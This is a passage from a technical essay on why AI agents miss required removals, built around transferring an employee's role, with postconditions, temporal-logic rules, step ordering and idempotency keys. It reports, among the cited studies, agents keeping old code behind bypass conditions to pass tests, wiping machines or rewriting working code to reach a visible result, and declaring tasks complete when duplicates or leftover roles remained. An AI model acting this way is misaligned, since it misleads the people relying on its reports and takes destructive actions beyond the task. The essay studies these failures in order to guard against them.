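Caution can still make an agent stop early. One task in *Bank-World* required the agent to hold a customer's funds and then arrange verification of the beneficiary. Sol arranged the verification in all eight attempts, Gemini in two, and Opus and Grok in one each. The missing step involved adding something, so the result is more consistent with the lean toward inaction that Toloka measured than with a specific reluctance to delete things.

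### Tools that add when the agent expects them to replace

If an agent expected roles to work like the owner field on an invoice, it would grant Dana the purchasing role, assume the approver role was gone, and report the move as complete.

There seems to be no direct test of this explanation. The agent that created a second incident isn't an example, because its update had already failed. Comparing a tool that adds roles with one that overwrites them wouldn't test it either, because the second tool removes the old role whatever the agent believes.

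A better test would keep the additive tool and change only its description. One version would read "assigns a role to a user", and the other would add "existing roles stay in force". If agents misunderstand the tool, the longer description should prevent many of the missed removals. But it might also prevent them by reminding agents to look for old roles, so the researcher should also check the closing messages from the shorter version. If an agent claimed there to have "changed" Dana's role from approver to purchaser, that would be evidence that it misunderstood the tool.

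### Training and tests that check only the new record

Developers often train coding agents by rewarding changes that pass automated tests. If the tests check only that the new behaviour works, the agent gets the same reward whether it removes the old code or leaves it in place.

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* measured how often ordinary tests can miss old code that should have been removed. The researchers took 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's change, and added a check that the old code was gone. Of 136 attempts by four models, 86 passed the original tests, but only 57 of those also passed the new check. Tests probably miss a smaller share on ordinary coding tasks, because the researchers chose tasks with many deletions.

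Models often kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it. In a wider set of problems, 29% of the changes that passed the original tests did this. Similarly, a company could add a rule that hides the approval screen from Dana but leave her approver role in force, so she would still have the right to approve.

The same researchers then added 12,800 examples of deletion to the training of a model with 7 billion parameters. The examples made up only 0.7% of the training text in that stage, but the model's rate of deletion avoidance fell by 13.9 percentage points. Its success rate on a standard set of software problems also rose by 5.3 points. Training can therefore reduce the problem, at least in one small model working on code, though this doesn't prove that earlier training caused the problem.

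Researchers have also paid less attention to removal than to updating. *Always-On Agents* reviews 127 entries on updating stored information, 66 on forgetting it and 27 on rolling back changes. Anyone building training tasks for agents may have fewer examples of removal to draw on.

### A general preference for adding

People also tend to add rather than remove. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams and colleagues gave people problems they could solve either way, such as stabilising a Lego structure, making a grid symmetrical or revising a summary. People often added even when removing was simpler. They removed more often when the instructions mentioned it as an option, so the wording of a request affects people as well. One later replication confirmed the tendency, and another found a weaker effect.

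*Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) compared 588 people with 680 runs of GPT-4 on the grid and summary tasks. GPT-4 added 70.7% of the time, while people added 57.0% of the time. When removal was the more efficient way to fix the grid, the share of people who added fell from 66% to 29%, but GPT-4's rate of adding rose from 54% to 69%. Asking GPT-4 to "improve" a summary instead of "edit" it raised the share of longer summaries from 76% to 96%.

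These results are hard to interpret because GPT-4 produced a symmetrical grid in only 8 of 340 runs, and Uhler and colleagues counted its wrong answers along with the right ones. Its additions may reflect confusion about symmetry more than a preference for adding.

Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, tested several models and found that their preference for adding or removing varied with the model and the puzzle. Asked how to make a tower of four Lego bricks and a tower of five the same height, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested adding a brick in all 1,000 answers, while Llama 3.1 70B suggested removing one in 98% of its valid answers. Given a ham and cheese sandwich with banana in it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always took out the banana and added nothing, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually took it out and added another ingredient. Yet when GPT-3.5 Turbo revised its own summaries, it made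 them shorter 98% of the time.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier on puzzles and short texts, with no records to look up and no tools to call. The closest newer evidence comes from the deletion tasks in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, where incomplete deletion was the main type of failure for 10 of the 12 models. This supports the idea that models tend to leave old material behind in code, but calling it a preference for adding doesn't explain where it comes from. Training may produce that preference, in which case the two explanations are the same.

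### Stopping once the main goal is met

People also forget final steps that come after they have reached their main goal, whether those steps add or remove something. *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (Byrne and Bovair, 1997) studies this mistake, known as the post-completion error. A typical example is someone at a cash machine who knows about their bank card but forgets to take it once they have the money.

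Revoking Dana's old role can easily become a step of this kind. Her manager wants her to start work in purchasing, which she can do as soon as the agent grants the new role. The comparison with human memory is imperfect because an agent's instructions and earlier actions usually remain in the text it reads, but the behaviour is similar. Gao and colleagues attribute the incomplete repairs in their tests to agents stopping at a visible sign of success without checking what remained.

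Stopping early can also explain some failures that a preference for adding can't. In some of the failed replacements Lai and colleagues recorded, the agent retired the stale item and stopped before creating the new one. If agents tend to miss whatever comes last, moving the removal earlier in the task should make them miss it less often.

### Agents that delete too much

Some agents delete things they should keep, which is evidence against a uniform reluctance to remove things. Several tasks in InfraBench use Cassandra, a database that stores copies of its data on different machines. Some agents were supposed to reconcile the data or repair a network fault, but they deleted live copies or wiped a machine to make it rejoin the others. An AI judge flagged only three destructive file operations among 16,511 recorded commands. Such operations appear to have been rare, but it isn't clear from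 the records whether the judge reviewed every command it didn't flag.

Agents were also good at removal when it was the stated task. In a test that required removing a crashed machine from a Cassandra cluster while preserving the rest, 15 of the 18 combinations of model and software earned full marks in all three attempts.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes much larger deletions. The researchers gave coding agents projects whose instruction file conflicted with the existing code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines per run. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote code this way, and Codex CLI stopped when the researchers added one sentence to its instructions.

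Better directions don't prevent every excessive deletion. Even when told exactly which lines to remove, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. An agent can also make both mistakes in one job. Yuan and colleagues saw an agent break a working test file in 115 runs, and in 72 of those runs the agent also repaired at least one failing test file.

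The infrastructure agents seem to have deleted things when that helped them reach a visible result. Wiping a machine could make it rejoin its cluster, but leaving the incident marker open didn't stop the data service from working. A developer who assumes that agents generally avoid deleting things may encourage them to delete more and end up with more wiped machines.

### An experiment to separate wording from search

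The effects of wording and search are easy to confuse, because a request that mentions a removal often identifies the old record too. Testing four versions of Dana's request would separate the two effects. The record that gives her the approver role is RA-114.

| | Old record not identified | Old record identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal not named** | "Move Dana to purchasing." | "Move Dana to purchasing. Her current role assignment is RA-114." |
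| **Removal named** | "Move Dana to purchasing and end her old approval rights." | "Move Dana to purchasing and end role assignment RA-114." |

In all four versions, the agent should receive the same company policy, that employees may hold only the access their current post requires. Otherwise, an agent that kept the old role when nobody mentioned it would arguably have followed its instructions. The agent should also have permission to revoke roles, which rules out missing permission as an explanation, and a tool description that says a grant leaves existing roles in force, which makes a misunderstanding of the tool unlikely. Dana should also hold another old role that she still needs, so that an agent can't succeed by revoking all her old roles.

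The researcher would run many such transfers in each of the four versions and count how often the agent made every addition but missed the required removal. The explanations predict different patterns in these counts.

| Explanation | Neither | Removal named | Record identified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording matters | Often missed | Rarely missed | Often missed | Rarely missed |
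| Only the search matters | Often missed | Often missed | Rarely missed | Rarely missed |
| The agent needs both kinds of help | Often missed | Often missed | Often missed | Rarely missed |
| Neither matters | Often missed | Often missed | Often missed | Often missed |

If agents often failed in the last column, that would suggest caution, training or a preference for adding records. The traces could then show whether caution was the cause, because a cautious agent would ask about RA-114 or decline to end it.

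For code, Yuan and colleagues have rough results for three of the four cells: a request for a repair, a request to clean up, and a request to clean up that lists the files. For all three models, asking for the removal made more difference than providing the file paths, although a path is a much weaker clue than a record's identifier. In the missing cell, the agent gets the location but no request to clean up. If only the wording of the request matters, the agent should leave most of the old code in place, and if only the search for the old code matters, it should delete most of it.

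## Writing down what must exist and what must be gone

"Move Dana to purchasing" describes only the new half of the change. Before the agent starts, somebody can supply the other half by turning the request into postconditions that a program can test against the records. This takes five steps:

1. List what the new state requires.
2. Query every system for records that now fill the same role.
3. Decide whether each of those records ends, stays or changes.
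4. Add frame conditions for everything the agent must leave alone.
5. Add counting rules, such as "exactly one approver per invoice".

The query in step 2 does the most to prevent missed removals, because it also returns records that someone listing them from the request alone might not think of.

### Dana's move, step by step

The new state requires Dana to hold the purchasing role and Lee to own her 12 open invoices. To find out what else has to change, the company searches its systems for everything attached to Dana's name. Suppose it finds these records:

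| Record | Where it is | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-approver role, assignment RA-114 | Access-management system | Ends |
| Payment-approver role, assignment AP-31, from a week of holiday cover | Accounting package | Ends |
| Place on the approval queue | Workflow tool | Ends |
| Ownership of 12 open invoices | Accounting package | Changes to Lee |
| Three colleagues' invoices waiting for Dana's approval | Workflow tool | Changes to Priya, another approver |
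| Read access to the supplier list | Access-management system | Stays, because purchasing uses it |
| E-mail account | Mail system | Stays |

The agent's original four steps didn't include the second approver role or the three waiting invoices. If it had followed only those steps, Dana could still have approved payments through AP-31, and the invoices would have waited for someone who had left the team.

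Somebody with authority over the transfer has to make the decisions in the last column. A record without a decision should block the change. Otherwise "stays" becomes the default, and old access remains because nobody considered removing it.

The company can now write the full list of conditions. In the pseudocode below, `before` is a copy of the records taken just before the agent starts.

```
MUST EXIST
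  Dana has exactly 1 active assignment of the purchasing role
  Lee owns all 12 open invoices that Dana owned in before
  Priya is the approver of all 3 invoices that waited for Dana in before

MUST BE GONE
  no active role assignment in any system
      lets Dana approve payments
  no entry in the approval queue names Dana
  no open invoice names Dana as owner or approver

MUST STAY THE SAME
  Dana's e-mail account and supplier-list access match before
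  everyone else on the approval queue in before is still on it
  Lee still owns every invoice that Lee owned in before
  the agent changed nobody else's roles

COUNTS
  every open invoice has exactly 1 owner
  every invoice waiting for approval has exactly 1 approver
  the approval queue contains at least 2 people
```

The counting rule for approvers covers both halves of a handover. If W is the set of waiting invoices and A(i) is the set of approvers for invoice i, the rule is

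∀i ∈ W: |A(i)| = 1,

or "for every waiting invoice, the number of approvers is one". An agent that adds Priya and forgets to remove Dana leaves two approvers, and one that removes Dana and forgets to add Priya leaves none. But an agent that does nothing also passes, because each invoice still has one approver, Dana. The company therefore needs the conditions that name Dana and Priya as well.

In a working company, other people change records while the agent runs, which can make a frame condition fail even when the agent has done nothing wrong. For example, if an administrator gives Omar a new role during the run, a condition that compares everyone's roles with `before` will fail. The last frame condition above avoids this by covering only the agent's own changes, which requires a log of who changed what.

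### Conditions that cover unknown records

Someone who knows about RA-114 might write the negative postcondition as "RA-114 is not active". The agent revokes RA-114, the condition passes, and Dana can still approve payments through AP-31. The broader condition fails, as it should:

¬∃r ∈ R: person(r) = Dana ∧ active(r) ∧ permits(r, approve payments).

Here R is the set of role assignments in all the company's systems, ¬∃ means "there is no", and ∧ means "and". The condition also fails if an overnight synchronisation restores Dana's role under a new number. The condition tests what a role permits instead of its name, because a role called "finance administrator" may include permission to approve payments.

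The set R covers only the systems the company can query. Customs and Border Protection's access-management system left out some applications, so a check that queried only that system could have passed while an employee still had access to one of them.

A negative postcondition can also pass because the query is wrong. If someone misspells Dana's user name in the query, it returns nothing and the condition appears to hold. The company can detect this by running the query before the agent starts. At that point the query should return RA-114 and AP-31, so the condition should fail.

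Conditions that begin with "every" have a similar weakness. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a condition that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers rated the condition "strong", but an automated check found that an empty result would always satisfy it. The condition also needed to require that every element in both lists appear in the result. In Dana's case, "every role Dana holds is one that purchasing allows" would pass if the agent removed all her roles.

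### A rule for every transfer

The postconditions above cover one transfer. To check a year of transfers, a company can apply a general rule to its event log: every grant made under a transfer is followed by the matching revocation. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the basic form is

G(grant → F revoke).

G means "at every point in the log", the arrow means "if the first, then the second", and F means "at that point or later". Together they require a revocation to follow each grant before the log ends.

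DECLARE, a language for describing business processes as constraints on events, has a template with the same meaning, Response(grant, revoke). *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses the template to require that a customer who pays for a booking eventually gets a ticket. In DECLARE's terms, the grant is the activation, which creates the obligation, and the revocation is the target, which fulfils it. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) points out that a log with no activation satisfies the constraint trivially. An agent that recorded Dana's new role as an ordinary grant, without linking it to a transfer, would therefore satisfy the rule even if it left her old role in place.

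The basic formula doesn't match each revocation to its grant. Suppose the log shows a grant for Dana, a grant for Omar and a revocation for Omar. A revocation follows both grants, so the formula holds, but Dana keeps her old role. A stricter template, Alternate Response, would reject this log. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives its formula as

G(a → X(¬a U b)),

where a is the grant, b the revocation, X means "from the next event", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". After one grant, no other may occur until a revocation has. But this would also reject a log in which the company grants both new roles and then correctly revokes both old ones.

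Matching the events by their data works better. An extension called MP-Declare allows this by adding conditions on the attributes of events, as *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) explains. For every transfer t and every old role assignment r that it replaces, the rule becomes

G(grant(t) → F revoke(r, t)).

Dana's transfer replaces both RA-114 and AP-31, so the log must contain a revocation for each. The rule still depends on someone deciding which assignments the transfer replaces.

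F sets no deadline, so a revocation nine months later would satisfy the rule unless the company added a time limit. The rule also requires the revocation to come after the grant. A company that allows either order can use DECLARE's weaker Responded Existence template, which requires only that both events occur. The company still needs to test the end state, because another program could restore the role after the log records the right revocation.

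### Changes that business rules make out of sight

An agent's tool call may set off changes that the agent didn't request. In ServiceNow, a workflow management platform, companies can write business rules, which are scripts that run when a record is created, updated or deleted, and one rule can trigger another. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system in which changing the quantity on an order line recalculates its total. If the total exceeds 1,000, further rules copy it to the request, approve the request and create an approval record. An agent that only meant to correct a quantity could therefore create a new approval.

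In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict such chains. They set up 64 fictional organisations on live ServiceNow systems, across six industries and three sizes. They then ran tool calls in isolated copies and recovered the resulting changes from the platform's audit log. After removing system identifiers and poor-quality records, they had 27,243 transitions, each with the starting state, the action, the resulting changes, and the tables and rules involved. The platform ran the rules itself, so the recorded effects are not simulated.

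They used these transitions for training and in-distribution tests, and built a separate test set called CascadeBench. Its examples use invented tables, so that models can't rely on what they remember of real ones, and each contains a chain of three to seven rules. If P is the set of field changes a model predicts and T is the set that occurs, its score is

|P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|,

which penalises both missed changes and false predictions. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 10% to 11% without the rules. They scored 30% to 32% when they could look the rules up, and 38% to 42% when the researchers put the relevant rules in the prompt. Training on the recorded transitions raised Gemma-4-31B's score to 91.6% on similar examples, but it scored only about 41% on CascadeBench, even with the rules.

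In one example, an agent marks a supplier's invoice as fully matched, and six rules then make 44 field changes across invoices, purchase orders, approval requests and payments. A model with all six rules in its prompt predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly. It followed the first two rules well but missed the new payment record and the later changes to approval requests. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues found the same weaknesses in a second example. The model overlooked new records, lost track of later rules, and treated each rule as changing only one record per table.

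These are older models on one company's platform, and Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues examined only two failures in detail. Still, an agent's prediction is a poor basis for a list of postconditions. The company can instead make the change in a test copy, see what the rules do, and decide which effects it wants. The audit log in Mishra and colleagues' system had no entry for a newly created record, so the company should also compare the tables themselves. A condition such as "no active role assignment lets Dana approve payments" also covers unexpected records, provided it is checked after the rules have finished running.

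Business rules also change. Mishra and colleagues had three models learn 25 hidden rules by editing records and observing the results. They then modified one rule, added another and finally removed one, without telling the models. All three models learned the modified rule and the new one, but none dropped the removed rule. Each model had met the removed rule's conditions at least once, seen that nothing happened, and read a list of active rules that no longer included it.

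Mishra and colleagues attribute this to how the agent learned. The agent had to explain any unexpected value it saw, which happened when a rule changed or appeared. But when a rule disappeared, an expected value was missing, and the agent's procedure did not compare observations with predictions. A negative postcondition makes that comparison explicit by requiring a program to check for something that should be absent.

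The same problem can affect a company's own list of conditions after a policy ends. Agents that relearned all the rules from scratch couldn't carry over the removed one, and their predictions were 3 to 10 percentage points better after the removal but worse after the other two changes.

### Who can write the conditions

The process owner, who is responsible for how transfers work, can decide which old access should end and when to make exceptions. Nobody can infer from the database alone that Dana still needs the supplier list but should lose her approver role. However, the process owner may not know about AP-31, and writing conditions by hand for every request takes time.

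Database designers can build some conditions into the schema, which defines the database's tables and fields. A single owner field prevents an invoice from having two owners, and a uniqueness rule can prevent it from having two active approvers. Schema rules apply to every program that writes to the database, including the agent. But they can't check another vendor's system, and a general limit on roles can't distinguish a role granted for a transfer from one granted for temporary cover.

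A language model can draft conditions for each request, but most evidence about the quality of such conditions comes from program code. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave models plain-language descriptions of 164 small Python programs. When they asked GPT-4 for a condition on just one aspect of a program, 77% of its answers were correct, meaning the reference program satisfied them in every test. For 96% of the programs, GPT-4 produced at least one correct condition in ten attempts.

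Correct conditions can still be too weak to catch errors. GPT-4's simple conditions rejected only 52% of faulty programs on average. When Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 to capture the whole behaviour, its correct conditions rejected 85%, but only 63% of its answers were correct. The most common kind of condition only checked the type of the result, like checking that Dana's role field contains text.

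*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) found a similar gap with newer models and code from 121 real projects. It counted a set of conditions as complete if the correct program satisfied it and every deliberately broken version violated it. GPT-5's conditions were correct in 48.3% of attempts and complete in 25.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 62.9% and 20.7%. In 16% of the incomplete cases inspected, the model had left part of an object's state unconstrained, which is the closest equivalent to forgetting an old record. Models also confused values from before and after a program ran, which could lead to errors in a condition about the invoices Dana owned in `before`.

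Models seem to have more trouble with conditions that need loops or recursion than with those that use words like "every" and "no". In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026), more than half of 24 models could generally write conditions with "every" and "no", and most struggled only when a condition needed loops or recursion. No model solved all 40 tasks. When the researchers added automatically generated tests, 9.6% of Claude 3.7's apparently valid postconditions failed.

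These models are all at least a year old, so current ones may do better. A company can test a draft list the same way, by making copies of the correct end state and undoing one required removal in each. One copy would still have AP-31 active, another would still have Dana on the queue, and so on. If a copy passes every condition, the list is missing a condition.

### When the author misreads the task too

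If the agent interprets "move Dana" as only granting a role, it may write conditions that check only the grant. Its work would then pass even if Dana's old role were still in place.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in code. They had five models write programs, kept faulty ones whose errors were fairly hard to detect, and asked the models for tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote without any code caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the difference. Someone should therefore write the conditions before the agent acts, without seeing its plan. This solves only part of the problem, because even the tests written without code missed three-quarters of the faults.

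Using a different model helps less than it might appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Both models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one data set and 60% in another, and more accurate models agreed more often.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether coding agents can correct one another's mistakes. Agents wrote 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to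 131.

A majority vote works less well for lists of conditions. If only one of three authors notices AP-31, a vote would discard the removal that matters most. The company should keep every removal that any author proposes and ask the process owner about the doubtful ones. That review is necessary because models also invent requirements. In a sample of 50 incorrect conditions, Zhang and Zhai found that 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. Dana could lose the supplier list because of an invented removal.

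If neither the request nor the policy mentions approval rights, several models working independently may write the same incomplete list. The search for Dana's existing records adds information that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the request, so AP-31 appears in the results even if every model left it out.

Somebody still has to decide what should happen to AP-31, and Lahiri argues that only the user can confirm whether a specification matches what they want. He describes TiCoder, a system that asks users about specific cases where possible interpretations give different results. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Dana's manager may find a long list of conditions hard to review, but can easily answer "Should Dana still be able to approve payments after she moves?"

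## Choosing the order of steps

The conditions for Dana's move describe how her records should end up, but not the order in which the agent should change them. The order matters because an agent can stop, crash or wait for a reply between any two steps, and the changes it has already made remain in effect.

### One tool for both halves

If both halves of a change are in one database, a developer can avoid the question of order by giving the agent a single tool that makes both changes in one transaction. Dana's new purchasing role and her old assignment RA-114 both belong to the access-management system, so one call can replace separate calls to grant and revoke:

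```
transfer_role(
  person = "dana",
  grant  = "purchasing",
  end    = ["RA-114"],
  keep   = ["RA-207"]     # read access to the supplier list
)
```

The code behind the tool does the following:

1. Start a transaction and lock Dana's role assignments, so that no other program can change them.
2. Look up all her active assignments.
3. If any of them appears in neither `end` nor `keep`, cancel the transaction and return the missing ones to the agent.
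4. End the assignments in `end` and create the purchasing role.
5. Commit both changes together.

Step 3 matters most because without it, an agent could call the tool with an empty `end` list and leave Dana with both roles. The tool should also accept an assignment in `keep` only if the process owner has approved keeping it. The developer should remove the separate grant tool for transfers, or the agent may still use it.

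Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends combining steps that agents often perform together. For example, a `schedule_event` tool can replace three tools by finding a free time and creating the event. The guide also warns that agents might "call too few tools", as when an agent misses a revocation.

Combining too many functions in one tool can make an agent less likely to finish its task. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same functions divided into different numbers of tools. The models completed 49% of tasks with four tools, 42% with eight to ten narrow tools, and 36% with one tool that did everything. With the single tool, they called no tool in 28% of runs. These were small models controlling simulated devices, and the tasks didn't measure missed removals, so the best number of tools may differ for a large model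 doing office work. The results still favour a tool for one recognisable job, such as a transfer, over a general `manage_access` tool with dozens of options.

Dana's other old role, AP-31, is in the accounting package, and the approval queue is in the workflow tool. A developer can still write one tool that calls all three systems. The code lists the steps, so the model can't skip one. But no single transaction covers all three, so the developer has to choose which change comes first.

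### Adding first or removing first

If the agent adds the new record before removing the old one, Dana can both order and approve payments during the overlap. Removing the old record first leaves a gap in which she can do neither. The better choice depends on how much harm the overlap or gap would do per hour and how long it is likely to last.

Let c be the hourly cost of the overlap or gap, h the hours between the two steps when all goes well, p the share of transfers in which the second step never happens, and d the hours until somebody notices. The expected cost of a transfer is

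c × [(1 − p)h + pd].

Suppose that an hour of overlap costs $2, averaged over many harmless hours and a rare fraud, and an hour of gap costs $60 in lost work. The two steps are normally one hour apart. If the removal is missing, nobody notices until an access review 500 working hours later, but if the grant is missing, Dana complains and gets her access after two hours. All these figures are invented, and they produce these costs per transfer:

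| Transfers in which the second step never happens | Add first | Remove first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 | $60.00 |
| 5% | $51.90 | $63.00 |
| 10% | $101.80 | $66.00 |

Adding the new record first is the better choice until the agent misses about 6% of removals. An hour of gap, with neither record in place, does 30 times as much harm as an hour of overlap, with both in place, but a forgotten overlap lasts 250 times longer. A company that trusts its agent to finish should therefore add the new record first. If it has measured many missed removals, it should remove the old record first or find another way to shorten the overlap.

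Sometimes the agent can choose the order just by comparing the harm from an hour of overlap with the harm from an hour of gap. For a lost bank card, overlap does far more harm, so the agent should freeze the old card before issuing a new one. If Dana were the only person who could approve payments, removing her first would stop every payment in the company, so the agent should appoint her successor first.

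A single change can require adding before removing in one part and removing before adding in another. The agent should give Dana's three waiting invoices to Priya before it removes Dana's approval rights, because otherwise those invoices would have no one able to approve them. It can then end both of Dana's old roles before granting the purchasing role, so that she never has the power to order and the power to approve at the same time.

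An agent told to remove first may still skip the removal and go straight to the grant, which leaves the same long overlap as before. The order is reliable only if software enforces it.

### Making the removal hard to forget

The agent should set RA-114 and AP-31 to expire on Friday evening before it grants the new role. If it then grants the purchasing role and stops, the old roles still end on Friday. In the worked example, an expiry date 24 working hours away would reduce the cost of adding first from $51.90 to $4.30 when 5% of removals are missed. With that expiry date, adding first would be cheaper than removing first at any failure rate.

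This works only where the system enforces the expiry date, which it won't do for a date typed into a notes field. The grant tool should reject the request until every role on the removal list has an expiry date, since an agent can fail to set a date just as it can fail to revoke a role. Someone also needs a warning if the grant fails, because otherwise Dana would lose her old access on Friday without having new access.

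**The new record can stay pending until the old one is removed.** The agent creates Dana's purchasing role with the status "pending", which gives her no access. A separate program activates the role once a search of all the systems finds no role that lets her approve payments. If the agent doesn't remove AP-31, Dana can't start work and asks why. The company has to accept a gap in her access, but it finds out about the missed removal the same morning instead of at the next access review.

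Researchers have built the same idea into systems that run agents. *Cordon* (2026) describes one that holds back an agent's outside effects, such as messages or payments, until the whole task passes validation. *Atomix* (2026) groups effects that must take hold together, delays those it can until the group is ready, and tries to reverse any already made if the group fails. With either system, the company still has to make "Dana can't approve payments" a requirement for activation.

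Some removals have to wait. Dana may need to finish approving the month's payments, or the old account may belong to an outside supplier who closes accounts only on request. In these cases, the agent can create a tracked job to end AP-31 before it grants the new role. The job should have a deadline and a named owner other than Dana, and if it becomes overdue, it should go to the owner's manager.

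A tracked job is less reliable than an expiry date because a person still has to act. The owner might also close the job without ending the role, so the job system should check the accounting package and keep the job open while AP-31 is active.

### What database and infrastructure engineers do

Database engineers have a standard way of adding first. Packt's programming guide *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* describes three separate deployments. Suppose a payments database stores each approver's name as text, and the company wants to store an employee number instead:

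1. Expand: add a column for the employee number and leave the name column in place.
2. Migrate: copy the existing data across and change each program to use the number.
3. Contract: delete the name column once no program depends on it.

The overlap between old and new is deliberate. *Expand/Contract* (Hodgson, 2023) explains that changing everything at once requires downtime and isn't possible when the developer can't control when others update, as with mobile apps. *API expand-contract* (Thoughtworks, 2021) found that few teams used the pattern for interfaces between programs, though it was familiar for databases and code.

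If the third step never happens, payments continue normally, so it is easy to postpone. But programs may stop updating the name column, and a forgotten report that still reads it could list Dana as an approver a year later. Nothing in the pattern automatically reminds the team to finish, so the team should create a tracked job for the deletion when it adds the new column.

When Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files, can't update an object in place, it normally destroys the object and then creates the replacement. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that the `create_before_destroy` setting reverses this order. Engineers have to turn it on themselves, because many kinds of object need a unique name or have other limits that prevent the old and new versions from existing together.

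In the default order, a failure after the first step leaves no object, whereas a failed deletion with `create_before_destroy` leaves two. According to IBM's *How to handle issues due to create_before_destroy and "deposed object"*, Terraform then keeps the old object in its state file, the list of everything it manages, and marks it "deposed". The next plan, a preview of Terraform's changes, includes the deletion again. That deletion may also fail, for instance because another part of the system still uses the old object.

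The deposed entry records an unfinished removal, whereas an agent that forgets to remove Dana's old role leaves no such record. But the repair IBM recommends could also end half-finished. An engineer removes both objects from the state file, puts the wanted one back, and then deletes the other by hand. If the engineer forgets to delete it, the old object keeps running and no longer appears in Terraform's records.

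Adding first can also destroy the new object if it has the same name as the old one. HashiCorp's *google_storage_bucket_object Destroys But Does Not Recreate* describes a case in which Terraform created a new file in cloud storage, then deleted the "old" one by the name they shared, which left no file. Both operations reported success. An agent could make the same mistake when replacing Dana's approver role with one that has a lower spending limit. If it revokes "Dana's approver role" by name, it may end both assignments, so it should revoke the old one by its assignment number.

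### Retrying without creating a second record

Suppose the agent grants Dana the purchasing role and the call times out. The system may or may not have added the role before the connection failed. If the agent tries again, Dana could end up with two purchasing roles. She wouldn't notice, but when she leaves purchasing, someone may revoke one and miss the other.

An idempotency key prevents a retried request from creating a duplicate. The caller sends this unique value with the request and repeats it on every retry, so that the receiving system can recognise the request. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Revoking RA-114 twice leaves it revoked, so that step needs no key. Creating a role does need one, because doing it twice makes two roles.

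Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that, in the first version of the payment company's interface, Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for every retry with that key. Stripe rejects a retry whose details differ from the original. It may delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is a draft of a common standard for the web. It says that a system should return a conflict error if it receives a retry while still working on the original request.

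Checking the records before retrying doesn't solve the problem when the first request is merely slow:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent requests the role, and the call times out |
| 20 seconds | The agent looks for the role and finds nothing |
| 30 seconds | The agent requests the role again and gets it |
| 90 seconds | The first request finally takes effect, and Dana has two roles |

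Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often nine models created duplicates by repeating requests to six simulated business services. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost never repeated it, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, the same six models created duplicates in 56% of runs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%.

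Waiting before checking again worked if the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait let agents carry out each action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait did so in only 84% of runs. Li also proves that no amount of checking can rule out duplicates unless the longest possible delay is known.

Offering a key on every action that could create a duplicate reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and agents used the keys in 98% of runs without further help. In slow-request tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The agent invented a new key for two other retries, and both created duplicates. The services were simulated, but the reason keys work doesn't depend on the simulation. Developers can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, since it declared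 the task complete in 90% of the runs that contained one.

The program that runs the agent should therefore create the key and store it before the first attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action, its details and a block of time. A retry then gets a different key if it falls into the next block or another agent takes over the job. A random key stored with Dana's transfer request avoids both problems. Jena and colleagues also warn that attackers could guess keys that aren't random enough.

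### Removals that wait for approval

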